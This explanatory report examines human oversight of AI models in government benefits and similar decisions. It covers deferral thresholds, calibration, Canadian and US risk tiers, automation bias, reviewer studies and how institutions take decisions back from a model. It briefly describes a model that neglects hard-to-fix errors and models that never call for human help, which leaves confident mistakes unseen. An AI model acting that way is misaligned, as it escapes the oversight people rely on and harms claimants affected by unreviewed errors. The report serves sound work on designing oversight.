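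It did this partly by neglecting errors that were hard to fix. In one run, it left every answer that overstated the scope of the evidence unreviewed. The errors were planted, and a fixed rule determined which ones counted as repairable, so the numbers may not carry over to real reviewers. But the benefits agency could easily have the same problem. Cases that one phone call could settle, such as a mistaken address, might go first, while a claimant with complicated foreign papers stayed at the back of the queue every month. A maximum waiting time would prevent that.

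### Confidence thresholds

To apply the deferral rule, an agency needs the model's chance of error in each case, which it usually estimates from a confidence score. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the model settles a case if its confidence reaches a threshold and a person decides the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model settles, and *risk* is its error rate in those cases.

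This works only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning the model is right in about 90% of the cases in which it reports 90% confidence. Suppose officials are wrong in 10% of a certain kind of case and c ÷ L is 2%. The model should settle such a case only if it is at least 88% likely to be right. If it reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, it will settle these cases and get a fifth of them wrong, when officials would have gotten only a tenth wrong. An underconfident model fills the queue with easy cases.

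Language models tend to state too much confidence, according to *Cost-Aware Abstention*'s summary of the research. *PRAIB* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of the same scientific papers and found that every combination of model and prompt was, on average, more confident than the median human. One model, Qwen, exceeded the human median by 0.50 points with a longer prompt and by 1.12 with a shorter one. If an agency uses a fixed confidence threshold, editing the prompt could therefore reduce the number of cases it sends to officials.

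Developers can correct the confidence scores afterwards by comparing them with known results. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 points to 3.3 without changing any of the model's predictions. When the model withheld its predictions for the fifth of crash records with the lowest confidence, its performance score on the rest rose modestly, from 0.522 to 0.560, where 1 is perfect. It was still wrong about many records for which its confidence was relatively high. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns against assuming that better confidence scores lead to better choices about what to review, and tests the two separately.

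### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for which cases the reviewers are good at. *Learning to defer* trains the routing rule on past cases where the developers know the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. Saketos and colleagues trace the method to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the model and the routing rule together. Later versions train only the routing rule, which suits an agency that buys its model.

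Suppose the model is wrong in 30% of income cases and 30% of residence cases, and is equally confident in both. Officials are wrong in 10% of the income cases but 35% of the residence cases, because they find foreign documents hard to judge. A confidence threshold would treat the two groups alike, but a learned rule would send officials the income cases and leave the residence cases to the model, because officials would make more mistakes on them. The model would still be wrong in 30% of the residence cases, so the agency should take this as a sign that it needs somebody who can read the documents.

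Recent results for language models are mixed. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested whether a small model could pass its harder questions to a larger one. On 1,218 prompts, a learned rule for choosing which questions to pass on did no better than passing on those answered with the lowest confidence, and the results ruled out a gain of more than about 0.4 points. The two models differed usefully on too few prompts for the rule to learn much. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) reports clear improvements, in image classification and in choosing between language models, from a new method designed to counter the known tendency of learned rules to favour the majority expert. Because of that tendency, an agency with ten generalists and one specialist in foreign documents might send too few cases to the specialist.

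In both of these language-model tests, other models received the deferred cases. People may judge a case differently because a model has passed it to them. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. An agency should therefore measure its reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, since it may be higher than their ordinary rate.

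Poor calibration can also make a learned rule unreliable if the rule uses the model's confidence. If an update makes the model report 95% where it used to report 80%, the rule will leave the model to decide cases that previously went to officials, even though the model is no more accurate. The agency would have to retrain the rule after each update.

### Tiers in Canada and the United States

The deferral rule can account for stakes through the cost of an error. If a wrongful suspension costs a household with children €10,000, c ÷ L falls to 0.2%, and almost any advantage justifies a review. But nobody can put a reliable price on losing a home, so governments sort systems into tiers instead.

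Canada's federal directive covers systems that replace officials and systems that assist them, even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The table combines the score ranges in the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with the effects and requirements in the 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

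| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of a decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | None required in each decision |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | None required in each decision |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

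The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The wording proposed in November 2024, in *Text changes to the Directive*, kept the division between the lower and higher levels. It added that people should check the quality of lower-level systems and be able to override them, and that departments should record overrides and use them to find problems. The May 2026 tool shows that human involvement still increases with the level.

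The scoring has some odd effects. Questions about the impact on people are worth only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than those about data. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would reach 31%, which is Level II. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance can reduce human involvement. A department with good enough safeguards deducts 15% from its score, which would move a system with 94 points from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision.

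A machine-learning tool for managing Employment Insurance workloads scored 30 points under an earlier version of the assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That score put it in Level I, which required no direct human involvement.

The US federal rules have a single tier. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) calls AI *high-impact*, whether or not a human is involved in the process, if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI used to decide whether people remain eligible for benefits or to detect benefit fraud is high-impact, so the invented agency's model would almost certainly qualify.

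Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

But the memorandum doesn't require a person to make each decision, and it allows several exceptions. Its requirements don't apply if an official documents that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt. Agencies must publish summaries of these determinations and waivers, which at least lets outsiders object. The Federation of American Scientists warns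 that agencies with little money, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to build the safeguards.

Both governments classify whole systems, so an agency still has to decide which cases within a system go to a person. Cases under the same label can have very different stakes. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching oversight to risk, and suggests that people could monitor a financial fraud detection system and step in when necessary. That may be enough when a bank blocks a card for an hour, but not when an agency stops somebody's income.

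### Approve but never refuse

An institution can also let the model settle only the cases that go in the affected person's favour. The DWP's system for advances pays some requests automatically and leaves refusals to staff. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid, under which software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

The case for this is strong where models often miss the people they are supposed to help. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In rural areas it missed 53% of them, although the government's geographic alternatives would have missed 55% to 67%. Nowak's own model was trained only on an invented population, so nobody knows how well it would rank real families.

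People can also miss out on help because of their place in a queue, without anybody deciding to refuse them. If there is money for 1,000 families and 5,000 are waiting, officials who start at the top will run out of money before they reach the family in 4,000th place, and it will get nothing. For the rule to have much effect, officials would have to look at some cases from the bottom of the queue before the money ran out.

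The benefits agency doesn't have this problem, because its payments continue unless an official stops them. Its automatic approvals lead to 80 undeserved payments a month, and dishonest claimants may gradually learn what the model lets through.

### Who calls the supervisor

If a model's confidence determines when a person looks at a case, the model partly controls its own supervision. When the model is confident but wrong, nobody sees the case or learns that the confidence was misplaced. Asking the model to call for help may not solve this, since neither model in Ali's experiment ever called for help.

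Saketos and colleagues explain how the problem can persist. Their system receives the correct answer only for cases it sends to an expert. If the model does well in the first few reviews, the system may overestimate its accuracy, stop sending cases and never get the data to correct the estimate. They therefore use the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the completed reviews, so the system keeps sending cases to experts until there is strong evidence that the model is accurate. By their formula, with 10,000 cases planned, nine right answers out of ten count as an accuracy of only 20%, while 900 out of 1,000 count as 85%.

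This works if the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, as Saketos and colleagues assume. But a provider's update can change that accuracy after the reviews have stopped.

An agency can rely less on the model by using triggers that the model doesn't control. A case could go to an official whenever a claimant disputes the facts, the household includes children or two sets of records disagree. Software can also ask a language model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, instead of asking how sure it is. This helps only somewhat, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

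Triggers don't catch mistakes in cases that look ordinary, so the agency also needs random audits. Suppose it audits 200 of the 9,400 unflagged cases each month, at a cost of €4,000. If 80 of the 9,400 contain mistakes, the audit would find 1.7 on average, and in 18% of months it would find none. If a bad update tripled the mistakes to 240, it would find about five on average and would almost always find at least one. An audit of this size would therefore reveal a large deterioration quickly but might take a year to reveal a small one.

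Under the deferral rule, these audits aren't worth doing, since each costs €20 and prevents at most €8.50 of harm. The agency should do them anyway, because without them it can't know that only 0.85% of the unflagged cases are wrong. The auditors must also catch more mistakes than the ordinary reviewers, who catch only 30% of the model's wrong recommendations. At that rate, the auditors would find about one mistake every two months and conclude that all was well.

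Nearly all the people the agency audits will be entitled to their money, so it should keep paying them during the audit. It could also mix the random cases, unmarked, with the flagged ones, as the DWP does. Reviewers would then have no reason to check the random cases less strictly, and the agency could compare how often they find a problem in each group.

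## How well people review a model's recommendations

In the invented example of the benefits agency, reviewers catch 30% of the model's wrong recommendations and overturn 5% of the right ones. Real reviewers vary a great deal. In one American county, child-protection staff resisted wrong scores caused by a software fault. In a European experiment, most of the professionals would have earned more by simply following the model's recommendations.

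### Green's objection to human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are guidance, and ten concern two controversial American risk-assessment tools. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces its output in a particular case, such as the official's approval at the benefits agency.

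Green argues that these policies have two flaws. They assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. As a result, they also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, so a government that might otherwise have to reject one can adopt it on the grounds that somebody will check its output. If the algorithm then harms people, the vendor and the agency can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to stop it.

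Madeleine Elish calls a worker in this position a *moral crumple zone*. The worker takes the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the passengers. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux illustrated the idea with two Boeing crashes. People at first blamed the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the plane's nose down. Laux added that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee the system effectively.

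Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed kind of review works, and get public approval before using it. Green doesn't conclude that governments should never use algorithms, or that they should let them decide alone. Under this proposal, the benefits agency would probably not get approval, because it would have to tell the public that 47% of its model's recommendations are wrong and that its reviewers miss 70% of the mistakes.

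Green wrote before large language models were in wide use. Later studies have tested the claim that people can't adequately review a model's recommendations, and their results are more mixed than Green's summary of the earlier research.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an official suspends an eligible claimant because the model flagged her. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, when they distrust a system after seeing it fail, even if it still does better than they do.

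Requiring a little extra work to reject a recommendation can make people accept more bad ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 American crowdworkers check carbon-emission figures taken from tables in company reports. The figures appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them, so the experiment didn't test any particular model. Participants who had to correct the figures they marked as wrong let more wrong figures through than those who only had to mark them. The same would probably happen at an agency that required written reasons only for rejecting a recommendation.

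The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but it had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted their performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

Language models may make automation bias worse because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. Expertise doesn't remove it, since dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system, according to research cited by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) in *Data Governance for Generative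 and Agentic AI*.

### Can reviewers stop a model from discriminating?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested this directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

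About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both models were random forests, an older statistical method, not language models. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

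The warning made no difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This weak influence still changed who got the job or loan. Professionals working without AI favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The reviewers therefore took on some of the generic model's bias while ignoring most of the useful advice from both models. Most reviewers would have earned significantly more by following either model every time.

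Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, to the same extent with and without AI. They followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, whom Gaudeul and colleagues cite, similarly found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. This *selective acceptance* seriously weakens human review as a safeguard against bias, because reviewers are least likely to object when they share the model's bias.

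The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In real hiring, recruiters know more about applicants than the six characteristics shown on the screen. The participants also doubted that a model could judge an interview at all, so they might follow a model more closely if they respected it. Doing so would help if the model were fair but increase the harm if it were biased.

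### Judges with risk scores

American courts have used statistical risk scores for years to help judges decide whether to jail people before trial. Supporters expected the scores to reduce jailing sharply and permanently. Some studies found no effect and others found a much smaller one than supporters expected, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). This is largely because some judges followed the scores much more than others.

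Judges' uneven responses to risk scores also affected racial disparities. In one of the reviewed studies, the gap between Black and white defendants grew after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. Each of those overrides would count as independent human judgment.

Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions when a risk tool arrived, then drifted back towards their old habits. An evaluation covering only the first few months would have overestimated the tool's effect, so an institution should measure its reviewers again once the tool is no longer new.

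Reviewers may also catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where human mistakes had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A benefits official who behaved like this would catch wrongful suspensions, the error the agency most needs her to catch. But officials may not lean the same way as judges, particularly in an agency under pressure to reduce fraud.

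### Child-protection staff who overrode the scores well

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its child-protection hotline staff a model's score, from 1 to 20, for most reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The model was trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home.

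The county later discovered that a fault in the system had been giving the model wrong data. Some database queries, for example, returned zero when they should have found something. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change whether an investigation was mandatory. The county was open about the mistake, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores and compare how staff had responded to right and wrong ones.

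Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They couldn't see the correct score, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a low score didn't fit a worrying case. This is good evidence that people can oversee algorithms, although it comes from one agency with a fairly simple model.

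Grimon and Mills (2025) found even clearer benefits in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial at another American child-protection agency with a sample of 4,681. Staff could consult a similar score for a randomly chosen group of the reported families. The model used a form of logistic regression, a decades-old technique, to predict how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. They could ignore the score, and consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

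When teams had access to the score, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams investigated more of the children who were suffering harm, whatever their scores, and fewer of those in better health. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where staff had expressed uncertainty.

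The teams' notes suggest why. The score summarised a family's history, so staff could spend less of a short meeting searching old records and more discussing what had changed. They contributed information the model did not have, such as details of the current allegation.

Grimon and Mills estimate that people using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical. Their finding also concerns how much a model helps experienced staff, not how well staff correct a bad model. But it suggests that the benefits agency's officials would do more good by ringing claimants than by rereading data the model has already used.

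### When people make good recommendations worse

Many researchers have compared how people perform with a model's help to how the person and the model each perform alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer does.

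They measured each difference as *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.5 means one group did better by half that spread. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The institution could therefore have got better results, on average, by using only the better of the two.

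The average hides a large difference between two situations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
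|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at identifying birds can probably also tell when the AI has misidentified one, but people who can hardly recognise a fake review can't tell when the AI has judged a review wrongly. Many of their overrides therefore make the result worse.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and the results may have been changing even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. But the latest evidence on generative AI looks much like the original result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In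 the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35).

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied too much for the average to predict what will happen in a particular office. Still, the two analyses found results in the same direction, and they share almost no studies.

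*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

The benefits agency's reviewers improve accuracy only while fewer than about 86% of the model's recommendations are right, and above that level they reduce it. If the provider improved the model until 570 of the 600 recommendations were right, the same reviewers would correct nine mistakes and make about 28 new ones, all of them undeserved payments.

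The evidence partly supports both Green's critics and Green's supporters. Review is likely to help if the reviewer is better at the task than the model or knows something relevant that the model doesn't, as in Allegheny. It is likely to do harm if a weaker reviewer has the same facts as a good model and makes the final decision. As models improve, institutions will move towards the second situation for many tasks. One possible response is to divide the work. In the 2026 analysis, results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers warn that other features of those experiments could explain this, but the finding fits what happened in the child-protection trial.

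An institution may also need a person for legal or ethical reasons, even if the model would be more accurate alone. The useful comparison is then with the person working without AI, and there is good evidence that the person and the model together do better than that.

### Why a reviewer may follow advice she thinks is wrong

Automation bias is a mistake in judgment, but a reviewer can also follow bad advice for sensible reasons. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who faces an extra penalty for being wrong after departing from a recommendation. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who released them against a tool's advice will be in more trouble than one who released them on the tool's advice.

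The same reasoning applies to the benefits agency. Let *p* be the official's own estimate, after reading the file, of the probability that a claimant is not entitled. Let *S* be the cost of a wrongful suspension and *U* the cost of an undeserved payment. The official should suspend the payment when the expected cost of continuing it is higher than that of stopping it:

p × U > (1 − p) × S

p > S ÷ (S + U)

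If both mistakes cost €1,000, she should suspend when she thinks the claimant is more than 50% likely not to be entitled. Now suppose the model has recommended suspension. If she continues the payment and turns out to be wrong, she also faces an audit, a reprimand or some other personal cost, *B*. Her own threshold becomes:

p > S ÷ (S + U + B)

| Personal cost of wrongly rejecting the advice | She suspends if she thinks the claimant is at least this likely not to be entitled |
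|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Equivalent to €1,000 | 33% |
| Equivalent to €3,000 | 20% |

In the last row, an official who has phoned the claimant and is 75% sure the claimant is entitled to her payment will still suspend it. The official has better information than the model and hasn't been misled by its recommendation, but the agency has made it burdensome for her to act on what she knows. Her signature will make the suspension look like an independent judgment.

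McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two changes to the model. It could make the recommendation that is hard to reject less often, and it could output "don't know" when it is unsure. With no recommendation to depart from, the official can rely on what she knows. They show that this can improve decisions even though it withholds information, but it can't remove the distortion completely.

Their argument is theoretical, but they cite Albright's work on bail, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. The theory may also help explain why the European professionals ignored so much of the AI's advice, since they faced no extra penalty in the experiment for being wrong after rejecting it.

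The agency could also change the penalties. If the official faced the same penalty for wrongly following the model as for wrongly rejecting it, her threshold in this example would return to 50%. Judging her on whether she made reasonable checks would be fairer still, because even careful decisions will sometimes turn out wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that accountability to others can reduce automation bias. This is compatible with the theory if officials must answer for both bad approvals and bad refusals.

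### What reviewers do in recruitment

In a British government survey cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

The ICO found less review when it looked at recruitment, where many employers had described their tools as decision support. Its *Recruitment rewired* also says that employers who involve people must do so consistently for every candidate at the same stage.

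Shortlisting was a particular problem. The law firm Blake Morgan describes the ICO's example of a tool that scores candidates and a hiring manager who shortlists those with the highest scores. The manager formally chooses the shortlist but exercises no judgment about who should be on it. This also leads to errors of omission, because the manager never looks at good candidates whom the tool scored too low.

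The employers in the ICO's study volunteered to talk to it. Companies with something to hide were presumably less likely to volunteer, which suggests that practice elsewhere is no better. The ICO did not audit the employers or measure whether their decisions were right, so its findings show that review was often missing, but not how accurate it was when it took place.

### Ways to improve review

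An official can record her own view before seeing the model's advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it takes time. The benefits agency would also have to mix in unflagged cases, as the DWP does with requests for advances, because officials who see only the cases the model has flagged know its recommendation before they open the file.

Studies disagree on whether it helps when an AI explains its recommendations. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis of generative AI found larger improvements over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, a biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

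The results may depend on whether the reviewer can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. For example, an official can check the statement "her employer reported wages of €2,400 in March" with one phone call, but can do little to check "her claim pattern resembles previous fraud cases".

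Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the earlier experiments. When people received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, the person and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone. They tended to do worse than that when people received explanations without feedback. The European professionals asked for this feedback and for clearer guidance on when to override.

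De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people with less time stuck more closely to the AI's first suggestion. This is a good reason not to give an official only 40 seconds per file, but it doesn't show that 40 minutes would be better than 20, especially if she has nothing more to look at.

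**Colleagues.** The child-protection teams discussed each case, and the tool improved equity more in larger teams. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on professionals' relationships with one another, with developers and with the people affected. Banks worries that confident AI output will discourage professionals from asking a colleague. An agency could easily have two officials discuss the difficult cases, though doing this for all 600 would be expensive.

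**Seeded test cases.** The agency can mix files with known answers in with real ones and check how reviewers decide them. The test files must include right recommendations as well as wrong ones, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. They should also look like ordinary files, because people who recognise a test will try harder.

Small tests give rough results. If the true catch rate is 30%, a test with 20 wrong recommendations could easily give a rate from 10% to 50%. With 100, the likely range narrows to about 21% to 39%. The agency could reach 100 wrong recommendations in five months by adding 20 wrong and 20 right files a month, which would take its reviewers a little over 13 hours each month. The results would also give reviewers feedback they rarely get from real cases.

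Laux would also test the instructions given to reviewers. An agency can record that it has told its officials about bias and error, but it won't know whether they can apply the guidance until it tests them.

### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Institutions often track how many recommendations their reviewers reject, because the number is easy to collect. The original reviewers reject 100 of the 600 recommendations, or 17%. Two other sets of reviewers could have the same rejection rate but very different results.

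| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| The original reviewers | 84 | 16 | 212 |
| Reviewers who reject 100 at random | 47 | 53 | 286 |
| Reviewers who favour people like themselves | 30 | 70 | 320 |

An auditor who saw only the 17% rejection rate would have no reason to prefer one group to another, although two of the three do more harm than good. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, since the 40-second reviewer and the careful reviewer with an excellent model both rejected 2% of recommendations.

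Changes in the rate are more useful. If it falls from 17% to 5% in a month, the agency should find out why. The model may have improved, the reviewers may have too many cases, or a new manager may have started questioning every refusal. The agency should also compare the rates for different groups of claimants, since the overall figure would hide a pattern like the one among judges, who overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants.

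To learn whether the overrides are right, the agency has to investigate a random sample of both the recommendations reviewers approved and the ones they rejected. If it investigates only the rejections, it will learn how often reviewers wrongly let people keep their payments, but nothing about the 196 people who wrongly lost theirs. The only mistakes its officials would hear about are the times they were too lenient, which would give them good reason to override less.

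## How people take a decision back from the model

An official who overrides a recommendation changes the result in one case, and the model stays in use for the rest. Sometimes an institution has to take back more than one decision. For example, a benefits agency may need to stop using its model for one group of claimants, or to manage without it because the provider has withdrawn it. Human re-entry covers all of these situations. It requires permission, people who can still do the work, and a plan for the cases that are open at the time.

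### One case, a class of cases, or the whole function

The agency could arrange re-entry like this:

| | One case | A class of cases | The whole function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An official doubts the recommendation, or the claimant disputes the facts | Mistakes cluster in one group, or the law behind one rule changes | The model fails, the provider withdraws or changes it, or mistakes rise everywhere |
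| Who may order it | The official handling the case | Any team leader, but a senior manager must confirm the pause within a day | The senior manager, or a deputy on call |
| What officials receive | The original records, the model's reasons and a note of what the agency has already done to the claimant | A list of everyone affected, including people already suspended, and the suspected fault | Every open file with its deadlines, the written rules and a list of everything the system does |
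| Open cases in the meantime | The payment continues | Payments continue, and the agency restarts those it stopped on the suspect ground | Payments continue, and officials deal first with people who are already without money |
| Condition for switching back on | The official has settled the case and corrected the record that misled the model | The corrected model passes a test on past cases from that group | The model passes a test on past cases, then handles a small share of new ones before the rest |

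Correcting the record matters because the agency runs its model every month. If an official clears a claimant in March but leaves the wrong income figure in her file, the model will flag her again in April. An archived White House blueprint from the Biden administration recommends that institutions record a new decision everywhere in the automated system, undo the consequences of the old one and guard against repeating the error.

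HMRC needed to pause a whole class of cases in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 people it investigated were eligible. The invented agency could pick 30 flagged cases at random from each region, investigate them fully, and pause the model in any region where at least 21 of the 30 people are eligible. If the model were wrong at its usual rate of 47%, a region would reach 21 by chance about once in 100 times. At Northern Ireland's rate of 90%, a region would reach it almost every time, after 30 investigations instead of 826. The agency would have to wait for all 30 results, because eligible people's cases tended to close first at HMRC, so early results would overstate the model's error rate in any region.

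Taking back the whole function is much harder, because the model both chooses which 600 of the 10,000 claimants to look at and recommends what to do about them. If a file takes an official 40 minutes without the model, twice as long as with it, four officials with 100 hours each could decide 600 cases a month unaided. But reading all 10,000 files to choose the cases would take 67 officials. If the four officials read 600 files drawn at random, they would find at most about 24 people who aren't entitled, whereas the model flags 320. A fallback plan has to specify how the agency will pick cases, perhaps from expired documents and reported changes of address, and how many more undeserved payments it will accept.

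### Why permission is not enough

People may have the power to overrule a system but be afraid to use it. The White House blueprint describes a patient whose hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She found the explanation herself, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

Others are willing to take over but no longer know how. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish company whose accountants had relied on a specialised program for over a decade. The program calculated how equipment and other fixed assets lost value, and it filled in the tax forms. It was ordinary accounting software and did not use a model to recommend actions. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general system that left much of this work to people.

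The accountants had full permission to do the work by hand, and no other choice, but one had lost the skill and another had never done this work without the program. They also didn't know everything the program had been doing. It had made one kind of allocation automatically. Managers left this out of the new system as a "luxury feature", and nobody made the allocation by hand. The accountants noticed about a year later, when the balance sheets didn't match.

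They recovered by copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checking new calculations against the program's past results. They also wrote manuals together, took courses and bought advice from the program's maker. The account shows that an institution can take back a function without knowing what the function includes, but it depends mainly on three people at one firm, so it can't show how often this happens.

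*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer study of an accounting firm, argues that reliance on automation makes people complacent, so they check less and learn less. Workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss of skill while the software works. If that is right, the benefits agency can't rely on its officials to tell it whether they could manage without the model.

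### A theory of surrender and recovery

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, offer a theory of what people lose when they rely on AI and what it takes to get it back. They separate two losses that happen at different speeds:

- *Attention* goes within a session, over minutes or hours. An official who has read recommendations all afternoon starts receiving answers instead of working them out. She can recover by stopping the flow of information and thinking the case through herself.
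- *Skill* goes over weeks to years without practice. A quiet half-hour won't restore it, and only sustained practice will.

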